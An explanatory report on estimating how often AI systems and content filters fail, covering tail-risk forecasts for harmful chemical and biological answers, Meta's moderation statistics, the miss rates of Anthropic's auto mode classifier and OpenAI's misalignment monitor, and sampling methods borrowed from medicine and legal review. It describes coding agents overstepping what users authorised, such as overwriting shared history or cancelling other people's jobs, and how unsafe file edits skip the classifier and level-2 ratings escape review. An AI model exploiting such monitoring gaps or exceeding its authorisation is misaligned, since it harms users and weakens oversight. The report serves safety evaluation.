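Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The value of −ln p then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 6.1 and then 4.1. The worst query in 10,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. The forecast is sensitive to the starting values. If the second probability had been 2 in 10,000, the forecast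 for 100,000 queries would be 3.9%.

The paper tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the risk from the worst query in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and 72% of them were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%. Within that margin, a forecast of 1.7% could mean an actual risk anywhere from 0.17% to 17%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

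Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. A smaller test used repeated sampling from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That assumption fails when attackers learn from refusals or users find new uses for the model. The method also needs a sample large enough to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. The tests extended that line by at most three orders of magnitude, while a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend it by six.

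*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* directly estimates the chance of any harmful output instead of using the fixed sentence. It also shows that running each request once can miss many failures. When Llama 3.1 8B answered 313 harmful requests once each, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Ordinary rewording of one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. A forecast based on one wording per question could therefore be far too low.

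The paper's method needs access to the model's internal weights to build a less safe version. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but they use its internal signals to devote more of the sampling to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

### Errors that no interval covers

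A confidence interval describes sampling error, which arises from the chance selection of test cases and shrinks as more cases are tested. Other errors stay the same size however many cases the developer adds, and the interval does not account for them.

The most common problem is a test set that differs from real use. When Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, prompts within the test sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking test prompts to real queries, finding no failures on the test prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. The tests can still be useful, since real attacks may look more like AdvBench than ordinary chats do, but no public collection of real attacks is large enough to check this.

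The way a developer picks cases can also bias the result. In Qiu's programming tests, choosing software projects with equal probability instead of in proportion to their number of tasks lowered the average score by 3 to 4 percentage points. The Trajectory Labs test used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Attacks designed for the newer models might succeed more often, which 7,200 runs of the old attacks wouldn't show.

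Grader mistakes and changes in the model's behaviour during testing can both make the measured failure rate too low. If a grader overlooks half of all failures, 300,000 cases without a flag support an upper limit of 1 in 50,000, not 1 in 100,000. If a model detects a test and behaves better than it would for a customer, the interval around its failure rate applies only to its behaviour under test.

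## What a filter's catch rate measures

A filter's catch rate is the share of all failures that it catches. The total includes failures that the filter missed and nobody noticed. These are hard to count, so companies sometimes publish the share of known failures that the filter caught instead. That percentage can be very different from the catch rate, even if the two sound alike.

### Meta's proactive rate

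Meta publishes a "proactive rate" for hate speech and other violations. Its *Proactive rate* page defines this as the number of items the company found and acted on before users reported them, divided by all the items it acted on. Kantor's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* puts the rate for hate speech on Facebook at 23.6% in late 2017 and about 95% in 2020.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed internal documents with a much lower figure. According to one of them, Facebook removed as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech, CNN (2021) reported. Kissane, in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, shows with an example how both figures can be right. Suppose people post 2,000 hateful messages:

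| | Messages |
|---|---|
| Facebook finds and removes before any report | 95 |
| Facebook removes after a user's report | 5 |
| Facebook leaves up | 1,900 |
| Total | 2,000 |

Facebook's automated systems caught 95 of the 100 messages removed, so the proactive rate is 95%. Those 95 are 4.75% of all 2,000 hateful messages, which is the systems' catch rate. If people had posted 20,000 hateful messages and Facebook had still removed only these 100, the proactive rate would still be 95%.

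The proactive rate can rise while Facebook removes less. If Facebook acted on only two user reports in this example instead of five, the rate would rise to 97.9% (95 of 97). Something similar seems to have happened around 2019, when Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This inflated the apparent success of its technology in its public statistics, according to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

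Kissane collects news reports from 2020 that misread the rate, including one saying that algorithms catch about 95% of hate speech before anyone can report it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had told Congress the company removes 94% of the hate speech it finds. That wording has a third denominator, the hate speech Facebook finds, and implies that the company leaves the other 6% up.

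Accounts of the internal estimate use different units. The document that Kissane quotes refers to less than 5% of the hate speech posted. Fox Business describes what appears to be the same estimate as covering posts that generated 3% to 5% of hate speech views. If Facebook was more likely to remove widely seen posts, the share of posts would be lower than the share of views.

Meta replied that people should judge it by prevalence, which it measures by having reviewers label a sample of the content people view. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.05% of views, or five in every 10,000, and acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Rosen also argued that removals are only part of the work, since Facebook shows suspected hate speech to fewer people when it isn't confident enough to delete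 the content.

Prevalence is a better guide to what users see because it includes the hate speech that Facebook missed. But it isn't a catch rate either, and it can fall because people post less hate speech or because Facebook changes how it ranks posts. A low prevalence is also consistent with the internal estimate. If automatic removal prevented 5% of the views that hate speech would otherwise have had, prevalence without it would have been about 0.053% instead of 0.05%, so most of the fall from about 0.10% a year earlier would have come from something else.

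### Wrong removals, counted in two ways

Meta now also reports how much content it removes by mistake. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. The precision of its removals was just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong.

The first figure is low mainly because Meta removes so little. It took down less than 1% of all content, so even if a tenth of those removals were wrong, they would make up less than 0.1% of all content. If Meta had removed only 0.1% of content and been wrong half the time, its wrongful removals would have been just 0.05% of the total. Precision is more useful to someone whose post has been removed. The share of all content is useful for judging the total effect on the platform, although even a small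 share is many posts at Meta's scale. For example, 0.1% of 200 billion items would be 200 million.

To estimate precision, Meta has people label a sample of the content it removed. Two people may check the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. Meta's *Precision* gives an example of 98% to 99% precision, but says that 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 removed items were "incorrectly identified as violating", which should read "correctly".

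Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Averages like these can hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025.

Precision doesn't measure what a filter misses, and a company can usually raise it by removing only the most obvious violations. Social Media Today made roughly this objection to Meta's figures, arguing that a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes but let more harmful content through. It cited a fall in the proactive rate for bullying and harassment, which is weak evidence because the rate also drops when users report more. The prevalence of bullying did rise on Facebook, but Meta attributes the rise largely to changes in how reviewers label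 the samples. The published figures therefore don't show whether Meta was missing more harmful content.

### One filter on several test sets

Even an accurate catch rate depends on which failures the developer tests. Auto mode, which decides whether Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code may take an action, has had miss rates between 5.7% and 81%.

Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. The first covers tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and narrow kinds of action the user has chosen to allow. The second covers writing and editing files inside the project folder. Actions in these two tiers go ahead without a check. The third covers everything else, including shell commands and web requests. These actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them.

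The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic leaves these out so that neither the agent nor hostile text in a file can lead the classifier to approve an action it would otherwise block.

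These are the published results, with the human testers from one of the studies for comparison:

| Test set | Dangerous actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Planted dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Planted dangerous commands, human testers | 1,053 | 86% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 142 | 81% |

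Anthropic collected the 52 real actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It calls them overeager, because the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had authorised. The set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are harder for the classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than 17%. With only 52 actions, the 95% interval for the miss rate is roughly 8% to 30%.

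In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history to do it. The classifier detects the risk but wrongly treats the request as permission.

The classifier less often has trouble judging whether the user consented to the synthetic data leaks. These include sending sensitive data to outside websites and putting passwords in web addresses, often in disguised form. Few requests could be mistaken for permission to do that, which probably explains much of the lower miss rate. The leaks are also more narrowly defined than overeager actions, so the 5.7% doesn't indicate how often the classifier would miss a mass deletion.

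The planted commands come from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. They refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

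Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the human approved, and that the human refused six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from these numbers:

| | Human refused | Human approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Both percentages come from the same commands, so case selection can't explain why auto mode did so much better than the testers. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's blocks would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

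The testers' 86% miss rate may not apply to engineers working on their own systems. The testers had no real project to protect, and a command that looks dangerous in a test environment may not seem worth refusing. Their attention also faded, and the share of dangerous commands they refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users may not be much more careful, since they approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, although most of those are probably safe.

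The 11% miss rate for auto mode also has limited meaning. The vendor's planted commands were clearly dangerous by design and probably had little to do with what the tester had asked for, so the classifier seldom had to judge doubtful cases of consent. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few dozen, the 1,053 results are much less informative than the same number of independent results.

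None of the 720 prompt injection attempts in Anthropic's other test of auto mode succeeded, but that result doesn't give a catch rate. An attack can fail because the model ignores it, which leaves the classifier nothing to catch.

### Coverage and recognition in an independent test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the 81% in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target, scope or risk is not. The requests involve deleting old branches (separate versions of a project's code), cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and clearing out stored files. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" while similar jobs belong to other people or tickets.

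The test worked like this:

1. For each request, Ji and colleagues fixed in advance which items the agent was allowed to change, using the ticket number, the owner and the environment (development or live service).
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated containers with simulated systems, with auto mode switched on.
3. The team extracted every action that changed something, 253 in all.
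4. Another model, Claude Opus, judged whether each action affected only permitted items. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

Of the 253 actions, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81.0%. The 95% interval for this rate, which accounts for several actions coming from the same request, is 73.8% to 87.4%. Changing all six disputed judgements would lower the rate only to 79.6%.

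Many of the unsafe actions never reached the classifier, because the agent carried them out by editing files in the project folder:

| Unsafe actions | Blocked | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier checked | 27 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 0 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 27 | 115 | 81.0% |

The catch rate for the whole system is therefore coverage multiplied by recognition, the share of the checked failures that the filter stops:

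catch rate = coverage × recognition

The classifier checked 91 of the 142 unsafe actions (64.1% coverage) and flagged 27 of those 91 (29.7% recognition), which gives a catch rate of 19.0%. Ji and colleagues emphasise that 93 of all 253 actions (36.8%) fell outside the classifier's scope, but that count includes 42 safe edits. Among unsafe actions alone, the unchecked share was 35.9%, which is close to 36.8% only because safe and unsafe actions bypassed the classifier at similar rates.

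In this test, poor recognition raised the miss rate more than incomplete coverage did. If Anthropic sent every file edit to the classifier and it still recognised 29.7% of the unsafe actions it checked, the miss rate would fall from 81% to 70%. If the edits stayed exempt but the classifier recognised every unsafe action it checked, the miss rate would fall to 36%.

The balance was different in each kind of work:

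| Task | Unsafe actions | Allowed | Allowed as file edits | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing stored files | 84 | 78 | 49 | 92.9% |
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 17 | 2 | 53.1% |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 17 | 0 | 77.3% |
| Restarting services | 4 | 3 | 0 | 75.0% |

Clearing stored files accounts for well over half of the unsafe actions and nearly all of the coverage gap. Without that task, the overall miss rate would be 63.8%. The gap also depends on the test's design, because the simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited those records directly, though Ji and colleagues stress that it wasn't trying to get around the check. In many real systems, editing a local record wouldn't delete anything from cloud storage. The gap matters more for projects whose files directly control running services,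 as is common in infrastructure work.

Anthropic gives two reasons for exempting edits inside the project. Checking them would slow down routine coding, and developers can review the changes later through version control, which records each version of a file. The second reason is convincing for source code that someone reads before releasing it, but less so, as Ji and colleagues point out, when a file controls a live system or when edits happen during an automated session. The exemption was still in place in version 2.1.288 of Claude Code, which *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested in October 2026.

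The classifier's limited input helps explain the low recognition. Checking whether a job belongs to the user would often require the list of jobs that the agent has just looked up, but Anthropic removes tool results from the input. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation. If the user never named a particular job, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a search from one the agent invented. A test made entirely of such cases concentrates on the weakness that caused most of the misses among Anthropic's 52 real actions.

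The classifier hardly distinguished safe from unsafe actions in this test. It blocked 29.7% of the unsafe actions it checked and 31.9% of the safe ones, so Youden's J was about zero. The pooled figures somewhat understate its performance because they mix very different tasks. In the job-cancelling task, auto mode stopped 46.9% of all unsafe actions and 10.5% of safe ones. In the restart task, the agent retried blocked commands one at a time, which raised the number of false alarms.

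Some of those false alarms may also be correct blocks under Anthropic's own rules. In Anthropic's example, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name. Auto mode is supposed to block this because the agent guessed the target. Ji and colleagues would count the action as safe if the guess was right, and the block as a mistake.

Ji and colleagues say that their miss rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, and they attribute the difference to the workload rather than to a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. They tested auto mode on requests at the boundary of what a user has authorised, so an estimate for ordinary use would also require knowing what share of real requests are this ambiguous. With auto mode on, the agent finished 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% without it, a small difference of about four tasks out of 128.

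The results describe auto mode as it was in April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed it. According to the August announcement, the classifier should now never approve sending code or secrets to outside parties, even if the user asks. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, and it receives the state of the project before commands that could discard unsaved work. These last two changes give it some of the information that Anthropic originally withheld from it. A retest by the safety company Apollo Research found fewer misses after some of these changes. However, the announcement does not include a new miss rate for the 52 real actions, and nobody has published a repeat of the ambiguous tasks on the newer version.

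### Where to set the threshold

A filter's miss rate also depends on how strong the evidence of a failure must be before the filter acts. Many filters give each output a score and block those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also blocks more acceptable outputs.

Rosen says that Facebook sets a high threshold for automatic deletion because it would otherwise remove posts by people who describe or condemn hate speech. But a high threshold also misses more hate speech. In an internal document that Kissane quotes, an employee wrote that automatic deletion at 95% precision was "never going to make much of a dent". At that precision, Facebook would make five wrong removals along with the 95 correct ones in the earlier example. A lower threshold might catch 1,000 of the 2,000 hateful messages, but if precision fell to 50%, Facebook would also delete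 1,000 acceptable ones.

Auto mode has no published score, but its two stages act like a low and a high threshold:

| | False alarms on ordinary actions | Misses on real overeager actions | Misses on synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can remove false alarms but can't catch a dangerous action that the first stage passed. It releases about 95% of the ordinary actions that the first stage flagged, about 11% of the overeager ones and about 4% of the synthetic leaks. Reducing false alarms this way therefore lets through a larger share of the flagged overeager actions than of the flagged leaks, so a developer might reasonably choose a different threshold for each category.

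Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, these would be the results:

| | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93 | 7 | 8,490 | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |

The second stage avoids about 8,090 false alarms but misses about ten more dangerous actions, so it avoids roughly 780 false alarms for each extra miss. This is a good trade if a missed action does less harm than 780 needless blocks. The trade is clearly worthwhile when a needless block leads to one retry and the missed action deletes some easily restored files, but it looks much worse if the missed action destroys a company's only copy of a database. If one action in 100 were dangerous, the second stage would avoid only about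 77 false alarms for each extra miss.

Even at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include a block, which Anthropic's announcement cites as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". Without knowing how long those sessions were, or checking the blocked actions, a reader can't tell how many of the blocks prevented anything harmful.

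The choice between thresholds also depends on an unclear measurement. The first stage's miss rate of 6.6% can't be a count out of 52 actions, because three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the unit, but it may have run each action several times and averaged the results, or counted something other than single actions. The 17% miss rate for the two stages combined matches nine misses in 52, but if it also came from repeated runs, the classifier may have missed some actions in only some of the runs.

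### A monitor with a review threshold

OpenAI's misalignment monitor rates the behaviour of coding agents from 0 to 4 and flags transcripts for people to read. Reviewers mainly read those rated 3 or 4, so the effective threshold is 3. A failure rated 2 is therefore usually missed, even though the monitor detected something wrong.

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI found that the monitor caught 100.0% of the misbehaviour in the OAI-repo-sabotage test set and 99.1% in BashArena. On the real internal transcripts described earlier, its catch rate at level 3 was 97.6% for the 21 clear cases and 69% for the 63 borderline ones.

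OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each transcript, so the 97.6% is probably 205 of 210 ratings. The five misses could be one transcript missed in half of its runs, or five transcripts missed once each. Repeated runs add no new cases, so even a perfect score would have left an upper bound of about 13% on the miss rate for similar transcripts.

The monitor's overall catch rate falls between 69% and 98%, depending on how many real cases are clear. If the borderline transcripts count as failures and real traffic has the same mix as the two sets combined, the rate is about 76%. If nine in ten failures are borderline, it is about 72%. OpenAI's two separate figures are more useful than either average because readers can apply them to whatever mix they think is likely.

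The review threshold matters even more for misbehaviour that the monitor's instructions don't describe. In OpenAI's experiment with missing descriptions, the monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at level 3, where reviewers would normally see them.

Sending every level 2 transcript to reviewers would catch most of these cases, but could leave them with too many to read. In the later simulation with GPT-6 Astra, the monitor put 13.62% of tasks at level 1 or 2 and 0.063% at level 3 or above. If a tenth of the lower group were at level 2, including them would increase the reviewers' work more than twentyfold. OpenAI is instead developing extra monitoring stages that would pass on lower-rated transcripts when they show a new or unusual kind of misbehaviour.

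The results with missing descriptions may still overstate how well the monitor catches new kinds of failure, because the experiment included only types of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about, with examples from transcripts it had already labelled. The test could not have included a kind of failure that neither the monitor nor the staff had ever recognised.

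## Finding the failures a filter missed in real use

Once a filter is running, the developer can review the outputs it flags and calculate its precision, the share of flags that are correct. If a chatbot produces 1,000,000 outputs in a month, the filter flags 2,000 of them, and reviewers confirm 1,500 as real failures, the filter's precision is 75%. But reviewers don't check the other 998,000 outputs, so they don't know how many failures the filter missed, and its catch rate could be 99% or 10%.

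*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) studies AI labels that mark job adverts as remote work. It notes that validations usually report precision, which doesn't count missed adverts, even though the missed adverts distort the results. Removing the false positives barely changed the paper's estimate of how remote work relates to pay.

### Verification bias

If the test result influences who gets checked, a catch rate calculated only from the checked cases is usually too high. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a standard correction for it in 1983.

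*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

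The correction scales each group up to its full size. The 100 abnormal scans would include about 67 cancers (50/75 × 100), and the 400 normal scans would include 50 (5/40 × 400). The scan therefore detects about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

Precision, which medical studies call positive predictive value, doesn't always have this problem. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, predictive values stay unbiased if the decision to check a patient depends only on the test result. If reviewers choose which flags to check for other reasons, such as how serious they look, the precision can be wrong too.

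The corrected catch rate depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the estimate would be 77%, and if they had found none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a cervical cancer study whose corrected sensitivity of 100% would have fallen to 70% with a single missed case among the women checked.

### Sampling the unflagged traffic

For the chatbot, the correction works like this:

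1. Reviewers check the 2,000 flagged outputs and confirm 1,500 failures.
2. The developer draws a random sample of 10,000 from the 998,000 unflagged outputs, including any that bypassed the filter.
3. Reviewers label the sample and find five failures, or 0.05%.
4. The developer scales this up to all the unflagged outputs, which gives about 499 missed failures (5/10,000 × 998,000).
5. The catch rate is the confirmed catches divided by all the estimated failures: 1,500 / (1,500 + 499), or about 75%.

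Finding five failures in 10,000 unflagged outputs gives a 95% interval of about 160 to 1,160 missed failures in total, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 56% to 90%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from having found only five failures. If the developer labelled four times as many unflagged outputs and found 20 failures, the range would narrow to about 66% to 83%.

Reviewers must also recognise the failures, which is difficult when only one output in 2,000 is bad. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes a "prevalence effect", in which people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. If the reviewers overlooked half the failures in the sample, the filter actually missed about 1,000, and its catch rate is 60%.

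Changes in labelling can also shift the estimate, as with the bullying figures mentioned earlier. Nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributes to better reviewer training and a changed review process.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have a similar problem when a lawsuit requires them to hand over relevant documents from a huge collection. They use search terms or software to find likely documents, and may then test a random sample of the remaining documents, which are called the null set. The elusion rate is the share of the null set that is relevant. It corresponds to an AI filter's residual rate among released outputs.

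Favro, the court-appointed special master, describes a disputed elusion test in the patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*. In March 2023, Deal Genius checked 2,397 documents from its null set (the documents its search had not returned) and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Favro estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained among 662,502. One extra search then found 28 more, none of them in the sample. Favro wrote that the elusion rate might be "misleading" and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search.

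A properly drawn sample of that size would miss all 28 documents about nine times in ten, so Favro had little reason to question the test's reliability because of them. The larger weakness is that two relevant documents are too few for a useful estimate, since the 95% interval runs from roughly 70 to 2,000 missed documents. Favro also points out that the null set contained many emails from outside the relevant period. These emails lower the elusion rate without reducing the number of relevant documents missed.

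Even an exact elusion rate isn't enough to calculate the catch rate, or recall, which also depends on how many failures the filter caught. If a search misses 530 relevant documents, its recall is about 9% if it found 54 and about 90% if it found 5,000. The chatbot's filter missed a quarter of all failures, even though only 0.05% of the outputs it released were failures.

Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn against reading a low elusion rate as high recall. In one of their examples, software selects 8,500 documents from a collection of 500,000, about 10,000 of which are relevant. A sample of 1,500 from the rest contains ten relevant documents, an elusion rate of 0.67%, but the estimated recall is 67%, with a range of 41% to 83%.

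That calculation subtracts the estimated misses from an assumed total of 10,000. Counting the confirmed catches would give a better estimate. If reviewers confirmed that 6,700 of the 8,500 selected documents were relevant, the same sample would give a range of about 53% to 80%.

Ahmadia and colleagues also point out that estimating recall to within five percentage points requires a sample containing 385 relevant documents, not just 385 documents in total, as is commonly believed. For the chatbot, where about one output in 500 is a failure, a simple random sample would need more than 190,000 outputs to contain 385 failures.

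The court order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018), a case about chicken prices, sets out a fuller test. The party producing documents samples 500 that its review found relevant, 500 that reviewers rejected and 2,000 that software excluded before anyone read them. A lawyer who knows the case labels all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The party then scales up the results to estimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found.

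Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but not decisive, because it also matters whether the missed documents are important or merely duplicates. A developer could likewise report how serious the missed failures were. The order's recall figure excludes documents that keyword searches had already removed, and a filter's test can similarly exclude outputs that never reach the filter.

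### Sampling more heavily where failures are likely

Most labels in a plain random sample go to outputs that are obviously acceptable. If the filter gives each output a score, the developer can label a larger share of those just below the threshold and correct for this afterwards. Suppose 18,000 of the unflagged outputs have scores near the threshold:

| Unflagged outputs | Total | Labelled | Failures found | Each counts as | Estimated misses |
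|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 18,000 | 2,000 | 44 | 9 | 396 |
| All others | 980,000 | 8,000 | 1 | 122.5 | about 123 |
| Total | 998,000 | 10,000 | 45 | | about 519 |

The estimated catch rate is 74%. If the filter really missed 400 failures near the threshold and 99 elsewhere, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 124, compared with 223 for a plain sample of 10,000. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the second row. The estimate would have been 79% if the reviewers had found no failures there and 70% if they had found two. A developer who labelled only outputs near the threshold would not find the failures that the filter passed with scores far from it.

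Pinterest uses a continuous version of this method to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) set each item's chance of selection in proportion to its views multiplied by a risk score, then weight each sampled item by one divided by that chance. A small minimum keeps items with very low scores eligible. In three policy areas, they found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label with this method as with sampling by views alone.

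Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%, and squaring it narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the original score, because a few items had very large weights. A less accurate score widened the interval but hardly biased the estimate.

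In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used weighted sampling to estimate catch rates directly. Their AI scanners read records of agents taking tests and look for flaws in the tests, such as answers left where the agent can find them. For each test, the team aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records, then weighted the results to represent the full set.

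They calculated that about 100 confirmed flaws would be enough to estimate a catch rate of 85% to within 8.5 percentage points, but they had trouble finding that many. For broken tools, one scanner's estimated catch rate was 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%. The reviewers could also see the scanners' output, which may have influenced their labels. The blind review in the chicken case avoids this problem.

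### Planting known failures

Developers can also plant failures themselves and count how many the filter catches. This requires few labels and can reveal a route that bypasses the filter, but the resulting catch rate applies only to failures like the planted ones.

To test auto mode, Apollo Research put synthetic attacks into real records of coding agents' work. After Anthropic strengthened the filter, its miss rate across all these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the filter's weaknesses. Mohl and colleagues used planted flaws to develop their scanners but left those flaws out of the reported catch rates.

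Planted failures can be more useful for testing the reviewers. Suppose the developer adds 100 known failures to the sample of 10,000 unflagged outputs, and reviewers notice 80 of them. If real failures are equally hard to spot, the sample contains about 6.25 real failures rather than the five that reviewers found, and the filter's estimated catch rate falls from 75% to 71%.

Feedback on cases with known answers may also help reviewers miss less. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and Caplin kept the share of abnormal cells at 20% among unlabelled cases but set it to either 20% or 50% among the cases used to give workers feedback. They recommend adjusting the share of positives in the feedback cases to reduce misses.

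### Comparing two detectors

A second detector can find failures that the first one missed. If the two work independently, their overlap also gives an estimate of how many failures both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many in the next catch have marks.

With n₁ confirmed failures from the first detector, n₂ from the second and m found by both:

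estimated total failures = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the chatbot's filter finds 1,500 real failures, a second detector finds 1,200, and 900 are on both lists. If the detectors are independent, the filter should catch the same share of all failures as it does of the second detector's finds, which is 900/1,200, or 75%. The estimated total is then 1,500/0.75, or 2,000 failures. The two detectors found 1,800 different failures between them, so they both missed about 200. The developer has to record which failures each detector found to count the overlap.

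AI detectors are rarely independent, because they tend to miss the same subtle failures. If there were another 1,000 failures that neither detector could find, the counts would be unchanged and the estimate would still be 75%, but the filter's true catch rate would be 50%. A second detector built to look for failures the filter misses would instead make the estimate too low.

False alarms can also cause errors by inflating the estimated total, as *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) finds in an example about recurrent breast cancer. The paper corrects for diagnostic errors and uses a random sample as the second list. A random sample is independent of the first detector by design, which avoids the problem of two software detectors missing the same cases, although the people labelling it can still make mistakes. In a simulation with about 1,000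 cases and a random sample of 100, *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) found that adding the first list narrowed the average interval by about 16%.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited the mental-health chatbot Ash using both a second detector and a random sample. Several of them work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. An AI judge screened 20,000 real conversations and flagged 800 for possible suicide or self-harm risk. Ash's safety classifier had already detected 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed 80 risk conversations that the classifier had missed. Even if all 456 involved real risk, the classifier caught at most 85% of the risk conversations that the judge found.

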